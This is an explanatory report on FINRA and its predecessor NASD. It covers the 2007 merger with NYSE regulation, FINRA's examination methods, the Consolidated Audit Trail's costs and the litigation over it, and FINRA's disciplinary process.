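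NASD's record suggests how this pressure can reach the staff. In the early 1990s it applied "customer service" to regulation and asked member firms to rate individual examiners. After one disciplinary action in 1992, a senior executive congratulated the staff on their service to "our market maker customers." Shareholders have a reason to want strict policing, because investors may avoid a market they think is rigged. But an exchange's reputation suffers only from failures that become public, and NASD's Trading Committee had discussed the pricing convention four years before the newspapers reported it.

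### The 2007 merger

On November 28, 2006, NASD and the New York Stock Exchange announced that they would combine their regulation of brokerage firms. About 200 firms answered to both, according to Labaton's *Regulators to Merge on Wall St*, and had to follow two rulebooks, which sometimes conflicted. Legally, the deal was a purchase of assets by NASD. Global Custodian's *NASD And NYSE Consolidate Member Regulations* reported that around 470 people from the Exchange would join NASD's 2,440. The Exchange kept surveillance of its own trading.

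The deal required NASD to adopt new by-laws. Until then, each member firm, whatever its size, had one vote for nearly every seat on the board. The new board would have 23 seats: 11 for public governors, ten for industry governors, and two for the chief executives of NASD and NYSE Regulation. Firms would elect only seven of the governors, and each firm could vote only for those from its own size class. Small firms, with up to 150 registered representatives, would elect three, large firms, with 500 or more, would elect three, and the firms in between would elect one.

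Voting ended on January 19, 2007. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that about 83 percent of the 5,058 eligible firms took part and 64 percent of those voted in favor. That is roughly 2,700 firms, a little over half of the membership.

Many small firms were unhappy with the result. The SEC (2007) received letters from 72 commenters, of whom 44 urged it to reject the by-laws and 17 supported them. Opponents argued that only about 170 firms were under both regulators, yet thousands of others would lose their vote for most of the board. They feared that large firms would dominate and that appointed governors would become a self-perpetuating group. NASD replied that small firms would have three guaranteed seats instead of one. This was true, but under the old system they could also vote for almost every other seat.

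Other critics worried about investors. Some thought two regulators were more likely to catch misconduct than one, and others objected that customers with a complaint against their broker would lose their choice of arbitration forum. NASD answered that it already handled more than 94 percent of such disputes, and that a single regulator with combined resources would protect investors better.

The SEC approved the by-laws on July 26, 2007. The Exchange Act requires "fair representation" of members, which the SEC did not interpret as requiring them to elect every director. It had already approved exchanges whose members chose only 20 percent of the board, compared with about 30 percent under these by-laws. The merger took effect on July 30, but the rulebooks took longer to combine. NASD first added the Exchange's rules on member conduct to its own, according to a separate SEC (2007) notice.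 It expected to propose the last of the combined rules within two years.

### The payment and the lawsuit

NASD had promised every member a one-time payment of $35,000 and five years of lower fees if the merger went through. The payments to some 5,100 firms came to nearly $180 million. A two-person brokerage would get the same amount as a Wall Street bank, so the payment was a much bigger inducement to the small firms that were giving up the most voting power. Some commenters called the payment an improper way to obtain votes. Others thought it was too low, and one put each member's share of NASD's equity at $300,000 or more.

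NASD said it could not pay more. As a tax-exempt body, it could not distribute its assets to members, so it tied the payment to the savings it expected from the merger and asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a ruling. It said $35,000 was the most it could expect the IRS to approve in time.

Standard Investment Chartered, a small California broker-dealer, sued in March 2007. It claimed that the proxy statement NASD had sent to members before the vote was misleading about this limit. A federal judge dismissed the case that May, but an appeals court sent it back in 2009, according to InvestmentNews' *Lawsuit over NASD-NYSE merger revived*. Another judge dismissed it in 2010, this time because SROs are immune from private damages suits over their regulatory work. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed in *Standard Investment Chartered, Inc. v. NASD* (2011), reasoning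 that the by-law changes were necessary for the merger of the two regulators, so asking members to approve them was part of NASD's regulatory role. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, as InvestmentNews reported in *Supreme Court smacks down B-D's suit against Finra*.

These rulings did not decide whether NASD had told its members the truth. The SEC had approved the change after finding enough evidence that NASD followed its by-laws, but it clarified in May 2008 that this finding did not settle any question of state law or bind a court (SEC, 2008). The courts then ended the case on grounds of immunity, without deciding whether $35,000 was really the limit.

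### Who watches trading on the exchanges

The 2007 merger combined the regulation of firms, but each exchange still had to arrange surveillance of its own market. NASD already did this work under contract for Nasdaq, the American Stock Exchange and the International Securities Exchange (an options market), and FINRA took over those contracts. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange's parent company also contracted with FINRA for surveillance of its US exchanges. When that contract expired at the end of 2015, the New York Stock Exchange took back most of the surveillance of its own markets, along with the related investigations and enforcement. FINRA continued to look for misconduct that spanned several markets, and the Exchange still buys other regulatory services from it.

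## How FINRA examines member firms

FINRA's examiners rely largely on a brokerage firm's own records and internal tests, so several FINRA rules exist to make sure firms keep those records and run those tests. Most examinations end with a private report and the firm's promise to correct the problems described in it.

### Choosing the firm

Suppose a brokerage firm with 200 brokers sells variable annuities, which are insurance contracts whose value depends on investments and which often charge customers for withdrawing early. FINRA sorts its members into five business models, and this firm would probably count as "retail." A FINRA risk monitoring analyst follows the firm throughout the year, and the analyst's assessment helps determine when examiners visit and what they look at.

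FINRA scores every firm in 11 risk categories, including fraud, money laundering, cybersecurity, sales practices and errors in calculating capital. In each category, staff estimate how likely something is to go wrong after allowing for the firm's controls. They use figures where they have them and otherwise make structured judgments based on sources such as past examination findings. A weighted average of the 11 scores puts the firm in one of four bands, from "low" to "high." Staff also consider how much damage a failure would do, which depends largely on the firm's size.

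An average can hide a single serious problem. If every category had the same weight and a scale of 1 to 4, a firm with the worst score for fraud and the best score for everything else would average about 1.3. FINRA gives more weight to the categories that can do more harm, though its description of the method omits the weights. Its staff also consider complaints, unusual trading and earlier violations.

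FINRA once examined firms on a fixed cycle of one, two or four years, according to an older FINRA guide. It now reviews the schedule every year. FINRA (2023) said in a podcast that it starts planning around March and settles the list of firms to examine by about October. Schedulers then try to avoid weeks when a firm's auditors or the SEC will be there. One examiner may handle a small firm, while a complex firm may need five or more, plus specialists in subjects such as money laundering.

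### The first request for documents

The examiners start by asking the annuity seller for documents, probably including its written supervisory procedures (the manual that sets out how managers oversee brokers), a list of annuity sales, customer files, emails and financial records. The firm should have these because SEC and FINRA rules require it to record its trades, collect information about each customer and preserve its business communications. It must generally keep communications for three years and its daily records of trades, known as blotters, for six. An examiner who arrives two years after a sale can still read what the broker knew about the customer and what he wrote to her.

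This fails when brokers use channels that the firm does not record. FINRA reviewed about 70 firms that it thought were likely to have this problem and reported in another podcast that about half had no issues (FINRA, 2024). At the others, the lapses ranged from one person's messages to widespread use of unapproved channels. Some brokers had listed unapproved messaging services on their business cards, and their firms had not reacted. Because FINRA picked firms where it expected trouble, the share of firms with lapses was probably lower across the industry.

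Rule 8210 lets FINRA staff require a firm or broker to hand over records, answer questions in writing or testify under oath in connection with an examination, investigation, complaint or proceeding. FINRA does not need a court order, and it can bar a broker who refuses. FINRA also makes some requests outside the rule. On a podcast by the compliance consultancy CRC-Oyster, Evan Rosser advised firms to check whether a request cites Rule 8210, because a request that does not cite it is probably voluntary.

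Like FINRA's other rules, Rule 8210 does not bind outsiders, though it covers people who recently left a member firm. FINRA cannot use it to make a customer testify, or to make an unaffiliated bank or insurance company produce its own copy of a record.

### The firm's checks on itself

A handful of examiners cannot read every file at a firm with 200 brokers. FINRA's rules therefore make the firm do much of the checking first:

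- Rule 3110 requires a system of supervision. The firm must write procedures, assign each broker to a supervisor, review transactions and correspondence, and inspect its offices.
- Rule 3120 requires the firm to test whether those procedures work, change them where they do not, and report the results to senior management at least once a year.
- Rule 3130 requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm has processes to establish, maintain, review, test and modify its compliance procedures. The chief executive must also have met the chief compliance officer in the previous 12 months.
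- Rule 4530 requires the firm to report certain events to FINRA within 30 days, such as a customer's allegation of theft or forgery, or the firm's own conclusion that it has committed a serious violation. It must also file statistics on written customer complaints every quarter.

The certificate under Rule 3130 covers the firm's processes, so a chief executive can truthfully sign it even if some brokers broke the law that year. But signing it makes it hard for them to claim ignorance of the compliance program.

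These duties let examiners compare one set of records with another. If the annuity seller's complaint file contains ten letters and its quarterly statistics show six, it has probably broken Rule 4530, whether or not the customers were right. If its annual test found that supervisors were approving sales without reading them, examiners can ask what management did next. A weakness of self-reporting is that a firm that never looks for violations has few to report. The testing duty in Rule 3120 partly remedies this, but examiners still have to judge whether the tests were any good.

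### What a sample can show

Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since 2020, requires brokers to have a reasonable basis to believe that any investment they recommend to a retail customer is in that customer's best interest. They must consider the customer's age, finances and goals, and the product's costs. For example, an annuity with heavy withdrawal charges is unlikely to suit a retiree who will need the money next year.

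Suppose the firm recommended 3,000 annuities last year, and the examiners pick 60 at random. (These numbers are invented.) They read each customer's file, compare it with the terms of the annuity, and check whether a supervisor reviewed the sale. They find no unsuitable recommendations.

If a fraction *p* of all the recommendations were unsuitable, the chance of drawing 60 suitable ones would be about (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is just under 5 percent. The examiners can therefore be 95 percent confident that no more than about 145 of the 3,000 recommendations were unsuitable, which is useful but far from showing that none were.

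If three of the 60 were unsuitable, the best estimate for the whole firm would be 5 percent, or 150 sales. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 1 to 14 percent, or about 30 to 420 sales. This would justify pulling more files, but the range would be too wide to determine how many customers the firm should compensate.

A random sample is also poor at catching one bad broker. If one broker made all 15 unsuitable sales, a sample of 60 would have about a 26 percent chance of including any of them. Examiners can improve the odds by sampling from the kinds of sales they already know to be risky. Suppose 12 of the 15 were among 200 sales in which a customer over 70 exchanged an old annuity for a new one, a familiar kind of abuse because the broker earns a new commission. A sample of 60 from that group would have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one, though examiners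 would learn nothing about the other 2,800 sales. FINRA's risk-based approach favors targeted checks like this one, which are better at finding familiar kinds of misconduct than at measuring how common misconduct is.

These calculations assume that the files are accurate and the list of sales is complete. A broker who describes a cautious retiree as an aggressive investor can make a bad recommendation look suitable. Examiners who missed Bernard Madoff's fraud had relied too heavily on records that he supplied.

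### Interviews and findings

Documents do not always show how a firm works in practice, so examiners also talk to the people who sell a product and those responsible for controlling its risks. These interviews are informal, unlike sworn testimony under Rule 8210. Before the pandemic, nearly every examination included time at the firm's offices, sometimes a week or two. FINRA now decides case by case whether a visit is worthwhile, since firms can send most records electronically.

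Examiners are supposed to raise concerns as they find them, and a senior manager calls the firm about halfway through to ask how the examination is going. The firm should hear few surprises at the exit meeting, where examiners go over the results. A FINRA manager checks that the evidence supports each finding, and the firm gets a preliminary findings report that it can dispute. The final report lists "exceptions," FINRA's term for rule violations its examiners detect, but leaves out small or occasional errors that they consider immaterial. According to FINRA, since 2019 examiners have also shared less formal observations orally instead of putting recommendations in the report.

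The firm must respond in writing and explain how it will fix each exception. FINRA then chooses among three main outcomes:

- It takes no further action, usually because the problem was minor and the firm has corrected it.
- It issues a cautionary action, which tells the firm that it broke a rule and must comply in future but is not formal discipline.
- It refers the matter to its enforcement department, which may bring a disciplinary case.

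Examiners consult enforcement staff before they refer a matter for formal action. In complicated areas, groups of specialists review proposed exceptions so that similar firms get similar treatment. In 2023 one such group was reviewing every exception under Regulation Best Interest.

Tom Mellett, a FINRA vice president, said in 2024 that most exceptions resulted in cautionary action. He also said FINRA had recently closed a gap in how it followed up on violations. Unless a violation posed a material continuing risk, FINRA had waited until the next examination, which could be up to four years later, to consider whether to check the firm's correction. It now follows up soon after the examination ends if the firm has not already shown that it fixed the problem.

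### Cause examinations and sweeps

The annuity seller's examination was routine. FINRA also conducts cause examinations in response to a complaint, a tip or one of the firm's own filings, and these may concern a single broker. If FINRA finds fraud or another clear violation in either kind of examination, it refers the matter to its enforcement department or to another authority.

In a sweep, FINRA examines many firms on the same subject, usually because it already suspects widespread violations. FINRA found a 70 percent rate of noncompliance in a recent sweep on crypto assets, according to the 2024 podcast. In October 2025 it began another sweep on how firms offer the shares of small companies, Business Wire reported. At the time, FINRA was warning of schemes to inflate the price of such shares.

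FINRA has also added "thematic reviews," which look at one subject across several firms before FINRA has formed a view of it. One review examined whether firms checked the information their brokers submit to *Barron's* and *Forbes* for rankings of top financial advisers. Most firms had good controls, but one fell short. If a review finds worse results than these, FINRA may follow it with a sweep.

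### How many examinations, and what they find

FINRA counted 970 routine examinations in 2025, enough to cover about three in ten members if each was at a different firm. Michael Solomon, then FINRA's head of examinations, said in 2024 that it usually conducted between 1,000 and 1,200 a year, with about 720 examiners and managers. FINRA's count for cause work is larger but not comparable, because it includes investigations and unfinished cases.

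People outside FINRA cannot calculate what share of its examinations led to a caution or a referral. FINRA filed 808 new disciplinary actions in 2020, 610 in 2023 and 730 in 2024, but those totals include cases that began with trading surveillance and cases brought for exchanges. The same statistics do not break down examinations by outcome, and each examination report is available only to the firm concerned, according to FINRA's *Examination Findings*.

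FINRA publishes a yearly summary of its findings. The latest edition, the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), includes chapters on firms' capital, their access to cash and the protection of customers' assets. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* (2025) picked out persistent weaknesses in how firms supervise marketing and annuity recommendations, along with newer concerns about online fraud and firms' use of generative AI.

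Some recurring findings are about basic bookkeeping. A thematic review of capital found firms that had misclassified assets and liabilities or recorded expenses incorrectly, and a few had less capital than the rules required. Some had given outsiders authority over the firm's bank accounts. FINRA had chosen firms where it thought a closer look would help, so the findings don't show how common these problems are across the industry.

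### What FINRA Forward changed

FINRA Forward, which began in 2025, is a program of changes to FINRA's rules and oversight. The main changes to examinations appear in *Strengthening Our Exam Program Through Innovation and Transparency*, a post by Reese, the head of examinations, and in a FINRA podcast (2026).

| Part of the examination | Earlier practice | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between routine examinations | Four years | Six years for certain lower-risk firms |
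| Advance notice | No early notice of the quarter | FINRA tells firms which quarter to expect |
| Trading data | Often a full year's blotter at the start | Requests for particular products or periods |
| Preliminary findings | One report at the end | In writing during the examination, if the firm wants them |
| First examination of a new firm | Less use of the firm's membership application | Three tiers of scrutiny, with about 80 percent of new firms in the lowest |

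Reese says that FINRA made 12 percent fewer data requests to firms in 2025 than in 2024, and that initial requests for blotters under its standard policy fell by more than half. FINRA's *2024 Annual Financial Report* (2025) also claimed a 56 percent cut in requests for transaction data in 2024, because staff could get the information elsewhere.

A pilot program also lets a firm report, investigate and fix a problem without having to respond to a FINRA examination of the same matter at the same time, according to Gibson Dunn's *FINRA Enforcement Announces its First Round of FINRA Forward Program Enhancements* (2026). Except in urgent cases, enforcement staff now contact a firm before sending a request under Rule 8210, so that the firm can ask what the staff want. They also contact a firm before issuing a cautionary letter. FINRA has put examinations, risk monitoring, surveillance, investigations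 and enforcement into one department, partly to stop teams from asking for the same documents.

The argument for these changes is that broad examinations waste effort on both sides. A firm has to assemble a year of trades, FINRA's technologists have to load them, and the examiners may never use most of the data. Weeks of answering requests also take compliance staff away from supervising brokers. Early written findings should also help customers, because a firm can stop a bad practice months before the final report.

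The longer cycle is a small change. A firm qualifies only if both the likelihood and the impact of a failure are low, and FINRA can still examine it sooner if its risk rises. In the May 2026 podcast, FINRA said that 40 firms had qualified in the past year. Moving 40 firms from a four-year cycle to a six-year one eliminates three or four examinations a year out of nearly a thousand, so it frees few examiners for riskier firms and reduces oversight of only a small part of the industry.

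The narrower data requests may matter more than the advance notice. A broad request can turn up misconduct that nobody suspected, but J. Koutros, a FINRA senior vice president, said of examiners, "We don't want to just go in wondering if there's something to think about." FINRA's risk scores rely partly on figures that firms report and on earlier examinations, so a firm that hides a problem well may look safe. Its next examination will then be later and narrower, which gives FINRA fewer chances to learn that the score was wrong. Advance notice gives a dishonest firm more time to tidy its files, although firms have long known that a routine examination would come eventually.

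FINRA says it will use the time saved on more serious risks. But it was also cutting its budget and staff, so some of that time may be lost to the cuts.

Some critics already thought FINRA was becoming too lenient. It brought 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024 and more than 1,300 in 2015, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). (FINRA's own totals are higher and include minor rule violations.) In InvestmentNews' *Critics question Finra as watchdog's caseload plunges*, a FINRA spokesman attributed the decline to fewer bad firms and brokers. In Financial Planning's *A 'kinder, gentler' FINRA*, former FINRA enforcement lawyer Tino Lisella suggested that more minor violations now end in cautionary letters or other informal resolutions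 that public data may not show. Better behavior, informal settlement and weaker detection would all produce fewer cases. Most of the decline came before FINRA Forward.

*Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (Eckert and Paredes, 2026), an outside review that FINRA commissioned, advised it to consider alternatives to formal action when these would fix problems or compensate investors sooner. The review did not cover examinations, and its recommendations were based on interviews and the reviewers' judgment, without any analysis of case data. It therefore offers some support for a more cooperative approach but no evidence on whether lighter examinations miss more violations. FINRA could test this better by fully examining a random sample of low-risk firms and publishing how often it found serious problems that the risk scores had not predicted.

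## How trading data are collected and searched for violations

An examiner has to ask a firm for its records and usually reads only a sample, but FINRA's surveillance staff start with a record of nearly every order in US stocks and listed options. Brokers and exchanges must send in this data every trading day, whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing. Staff can search all of the orders and compare what one customer did through several brokers. But staff can learn little from the data about why people traded. An order record may show that a retiree bought a risky stock, but not that her broker told her it was safe.

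Most of this record is now in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The exchanges and FINRA took twelve years to complete it after the SEC ordered it. It has cost far more to run than the SEC expected, and in November 2026 the SEC proposed to take it over.

### Blue sheets, OATS and TRACE

For decades, regulators investigated suspicious trading by sending brokers questionnaires called "blue sheets," after the color of the paper. An electronic version dates from the late 1980s and is still in use. A blue sheet identifies the customer behind each completed trade, but it leaves out orders that the customer changed or cancelled. Regulators also have to suspect something before they know which trades to ask about.

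NASD agreed to build the Order Audit Trail System (OATS) in its 1996 settlement. OATS recorded orders as well as trades, at first only for Nasdaq stocks and eventually for all exchange-listed stocks. Several options exchanges had to build their own audit trail after a similar settlement in 2000. FINRA combined OATS with data from the exchanges it monitored under contract. But according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), piecing together activity across the whole market from these sources was still slow and prone to error, because their formats differed and some had no common field that would let an analyst match an order in one with a trade in another.

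Since 2002, brokers have reported corporate bond trades to a separate system, the Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE), which FINRA runs and which now covers other kinds of debt too. TRACE collects completed trades rather than orders, but that is enough to catch some abuses. If a dealer buys a bond for $980 and sells it to a customer a few minutes later for $1,030, a program can flag the $50 markup by comparing the two reports.

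### The flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stock indices fell steeply and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. This "flash crash" temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published their joint account of the crash on September 30, nearly five months later. The staff had to gather order data from many exchanges and firms before they could establish what had happened in a few minutes of trading. They also spent some of that time on analysis and interviews, which no database could have replaced.

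Their report traced the crash partly to a very large sale of stock-index futures. The CAT covers stocks and options but not futures, so it could supply only part of the evidence for a similar investigation today.

### What the CAT records about an order

In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to design and build a single audit trail together, now called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC approved their plan in November 2016. FINRA retired its older Order Audit Trail System (OATS) in September 2021, once it was satisfied that the CAT was accurate enough. In July 2024 the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the CAT was fully implemented. A FINRA subsidiary, FINRA CAT, operates the database.

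The customer in Ohio who bought 100 shares would leave several records in the CAT. Her broker reports when it received the order, along with the stock, number of shares, price or type of order, and a code for the customer. More reports follow when the broker sends the order to an exchange and when the exchange receives and fills it. If she had changed or cancelled the order, the CAT would have recorded that too.

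The system then joins these reports in what the plan calls a "daisy chain." Suppose the broker labels her order A17 and sends it to the exchange as R52. The broker reports both labels. The exchange reports that it received order R52, relabeled it X9 and filled it. Because each report shares a label with the next, the system can match A17, R52 and X9 as the same order, and it gives them a single CAT identifier. An analyst can then follow the order from the customer to the trade. A separate customer code lets analysts find the same person's orders at other brokers.

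The 2016 plan gave firms until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report. For a Monday trade, firms had until Thursday morning to correct errors, and regulators would get the corrected, linked data by the following Monday morning. The SEC originally proposed real-time reporting but dropped the idea, so the CAT can help regulators reconstruct a crash afterward but not stop one in progress.

The plan initially allowed up to 5 percent of reports to contain errors. The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day, so an error rate of 0.1 percent would have meant about 600 million faulty records a day. If a broker reports the label R52 as R25, the exchange's records no longer lead back to the customer.

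### A layering scheme on two exchanges

In layering, a trader places multiple orders that he does not intend to fill, so that others misjudge supply or demand. He then trades at the distorted price and cancels those orders.

In this invented example, the highest bid for a stock is $20.00 and the lowest ask is $20.02 on both exchanges. The trader owns 5,000 shares and wants more than $20.00 for them. He uses two brokers, and each sends his orders to a different exchange.

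| Time | Exchange A (broker 1) | Exchange B (broker 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | | He offers 5,000 shares at $20.05 |
| 10:00:01.0 | He bids for 20,000 shares at prices from $19.98 to $20.01 | |
| 10:00:03.0 | | Another trader buys his 5,000 shares at $20.05 |
| 10:00:03.2 | He cancels all his bids | |

The bids on Exchange A make it look as if a large buyer has arrived. Other traders expect the price to rise, so they buy the shares on offer at $20.02, $20.03 and $20.04, and then his shares at $20.05. His bids are below these prices and are unlikely to be filled before he cancels them. He makes $250 more than he would have by selling at $20.00, and he can repeat the trick many times a day.

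Exchange A has a record of a trader placing bids and cancelling them about two seconds later. Honest market makers do the same all day as prices move, and this trader sold nothing on Exchange A, so he does not appear to have gained from it. Exchange B has a record of an ordinary offer to sell that was filled at its stated price. Its staff can see from public data that bids appeared on Exchange A, but not who placed them. The two brokers know no more than the exchanges.

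Blue sheets would show only the sale, because the bids never became trades. OATS held both sets of orders but had no customer code shared by all brokers, so the bids and the sale would have looked as if they came from two people.

With the CAT, a program can check each sale for bids that the same customer placed in the same stock, on any exchange, shortly before the sale and cancelled shortly after it. One match proves very little. If the pattern accompanies 300 of the customer's 320 sales in a month, coincidence is unlikely, and an analyst should move from surveillance to an ordinary investigation, with requests for documents. The analyst would still need evidence that the customer never meant to buy, which might come from his messages or his answers to questions.

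The trader could make this harder by having an accomplice place the bids, since the accomplice would have a different customer code. He could also manipulate the price through futures, which the CAT does not record. The plan allows brokers' clocks to differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds. That does not matter when events are two seconds apart, but if two brokers report events ten milliseconds apart, the CAT cannot reliably show which came first.

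The SEC says the CAT is the only source that gives regulators order-level data across markets. CNA reports that the SEC has cited CAT data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (front-running is trading ahead of someone else's large order). These are good reasons to think the CAT is useful, but they don't show how many cases regulators would have missed without it, which one would need to know to judge whether it is worth the money.

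### Running costs

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges and FINRA initially approved a budget of more than $248 million for 2025, over four times as much. After the SEC relaxed some requirements, they budgeted about $156 million for 2026.

The cost of building the CAT is less certain. Jones Day (2025) put it at more than $1 billion, but the law firm represented Citadel Securities, a large broker-dealer, in a lawsuit over the CAT's funding, and Citadel had an interest in a high figure.

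Much of the overrun in running costs came from trading volume. The 2016 plan was based on a forecast of about 14.6 trillion records a year, less than a tenth of what the CAT received in 2024. Options were a major cause of the growth. The options markets published 8.8 billion quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion by March 2025. The 2016 cost estimate works out to about $3.80 per million expected records, while the 2025 budget works out to about $1.60 per million records received in 2024. This suggests that the SEC's worst mistake was in forecasting data volume, though it doesn't prove that the CAT was managed well, because the two counts may define a record differently and computing became cheaper over the decade.

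In 2025, exchanges proposed excluding the quotes of options market makers from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). That September, the SEC gave the exchanges and FINRA conditional relief from several requirements. For example, they no longer had to link each order to the public prices at the time, although the CAT still has to supply those prices. The SEC approved further cuts in 2026 and says the changes together have lowered projected annual costs by more than $100 million. Part of the lower cost reflects a less capable system, since removing data or processing may make some searches harder.

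### Personal data

As originally planned, the CAT would have held customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and Social Security numbers. Critics objected that a hacker could steal the details of millions of investors, and that the government could watch people's investments without suspecting them of a crime.

The SEC gave way in stages. In 2020 it exempted the exchanges and FINRA from collecting Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it extended the exemption to the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. In January 2026 it issued an order that made these exemptions permanent, applied them to foreigners and companies as well, and allowed the deletion of data that the CAT already held.

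FINRA and the SEC can still use the customer code to follow one customer's trading, but they have to get the name from a broker, through a blue sheet or a manual request. This adds a fairly short step to an investigation like the layering case, because the records show which brokers to ask. The benefit is that a thief who copied the database would get coded trading histories instead of investors' names.

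The change addresses the objection about hacking better than the one about government surveillance, because the government can still collect everyone's trades and ask for a name later. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal advocacy group, says in its press release *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) that Congress never authorized the CAT and that its costs are a tax on investors that no legislature passed. A separate lawsuit in Texas also disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT, and in February 2026 the court agreed to keep that case on hold until mid-July.

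### The fight over funding

Under a 2023 SEC funding order, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchange or FINRA would each pay a third of the cost attached to each trade. But the order also let the exchanges and FINRA pass their third on to their members. Brokers could therefore end up paying the full cost, while the exchanges and FINRA controlled the budget and had little reason to economize.

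Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, a trade group, sued, arguing that the CAT itself was unlawful and that the SEC had failed to justify letting the exchanges and FINRA pass on all their costs. In July 2025 a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit (2025), vacated the order as arbitrary and capricious. According to National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025), the court objected to the pass-through and to the SEC's reliance on an outdated economic analysis. The court delayed the effect of its decision for 60 days so that the SEC could respond, and left the CAT in place.

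The ruling threatened to leave the CAT without income. The exchanges and FINRA own the system through a company, CAT LLC, and its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) assumed no revenue for 2026. The budget projected a reserve of $119.1 million at the start of the year, which would run out by the end of September.

In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement that again splits the costs into thirds, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The fee for May to December 2026 is $0.000001 per share, or the equivalent in options, according to an SEC notice (2026). Each side's broker would owe a hundredth of a cent on the Ohio customer's 100 shares. That is trivial on her trade, but a large trading firm pays the fee on enormous volumes. FINRA (2026) also filed a separate charge for pre-2022 costs that brokers had not yet been billed for.

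Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association went back to the Eleventh Circuit within days of the SEC's decision. SIFMA, a larger trade association for brokers, supported their challenge and their request to suspend the new order in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026). Senator Tom Cotton and 11 other members of Congress also filed a brief supporting them.

### The SEC's plan to take control

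The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wanted a more permanent solution. The SEC asked for comments on the whole system in April 2026, and in August Atkins announced a plan to move it under the SEC's control. The transition would probably last until late 2027, according to Markets Media's *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should Be Made to CAT*.

On November 20 the SEC formally proposed to repeal Rule 613. Under a new Rule 17a-26, brokers, exchanges and FINRA would send substantially the same data to the SEC or a contractor it chose. The 29 exchanges and associations that now own the CAT would lose control of it but could still use the data, so FINRA could continue its surveillance. The public has until January 25, 2027 to comment, as Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports.

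The proposal would also drop the CAT's numerical limits on reporting errors. Each firm would instead have to correct its mistakes and review its written correction procedures every year. Firms would have more freedom to design their own controls, but regulators would lose a simple test of whether reporting was good enough.

Congress would fund the CAT through the SEC's budget. The industry would still pay, because the fee on securities transactions covers that budget. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* notes that the SEC expects exchanges and FINRA to pass this fee on to their members and customers. Investors would probably still bear much of the cost, but an agency that answers to Congress would decide how much to spend. However, Congress may give the SEC too little money to run the system well.

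Brokers had asked for this change. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blamed the exchanges' and FINRA's control of the CAT for insular decisions and large cost overruns. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the American Securities Association also welcomed the proposal and that its president, Chris Iacovella, called the old system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information." Government ownership may not protect that information better. Randall also mentions a recent lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data, and people who fear government surveillance have little reason to prefer a database the government runs.

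## How FINRA punishes firms and brokers

FINRA's examiners, investigators and surveillance analysts refer suspected violations to its enforcement lawyers, who rarely find cases themselves. Most cases against firms end in a negotiated settlement. A firm or broker who refuses to settle can demand a hearing and then appeal within FINRA, to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The whole process can take more than ten years.

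### Investigation and settlement

Suppose examiners refer the annuity seller to enforcement because its supervisors approved unsuitable sales. FINRA's enforcement lawyers now hold an introductory meeting with the firm to explain their concerns, and they must update the firm at least every 90 days. They can use Rule 8210 to demand more records or take sworn testimony. They then review whether the evidence is sufficient, which FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-17* lists as one of its safeguards.

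If the lawyers still favor formal discipline, they tell the firm the proposed charges and the main evidence in a "Wells call," named after John Wells, who led an SEC advisory committee on enforcement in 1972. A written Wells notice usually accompanies or follows the call. The firm has at least 30 days to argue in writing that FINRA should not bring the case. According to The National Law Review's *FINRA Enforcement Review Calls for Major Reforms*, this has generally been a firm's first chance to answer the charges in writing.

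A firm that agrees to a penalty signs a Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent (AWC), which sets out FINRA's findings and the penalty. The firm usually neither admits nor denies the findings. It gives up its rights to a hearing and to appeal, according to *AWC Attorney and FINRA Lawyer*, a law firm's guide for potential clients. In a typical settlement from November 2025, Wedbush Securities accepted a censure and a $150,000 fine for failing to keep control of customers' securities (FINRA (2026)). FINRA has a quicker procedure for some minor violations, with fines of up to $2,500.

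FINRA's Office of Disciplinary Affairs must approve every settlement and authorize every complaint. The office is independent of the enforcement lawyers, but all its members are FINRA staff. FINRA's by-laws give the power to approve settlements to the National Adjudicatory Council (NAC), a committee of industry and non-industry members that also hears appeals. The NAC delegated this power to the office years ago, so in practice the firm is the only party outside FINRA's staff that has to agree to a settlement. In their 2026 outside review, Eckert and Paredes advised FINRA to reconsider the delegation.

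Firms have strong reasons to settle. A firm that contests a case must normally go through three rounds of argument, paying lawyers throughout, before it reaches a court. FINRA also has no fixed deadline for bringing a case, although the SEC once found it unfair for the New York Stock Exchange to start one about fourteen years after the first misconduct. Eckert and Paredes recommended that FINRA follow the federal time limits for violations of federal securities law and suggested a limit of about five years for most other violations.

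### A contested case

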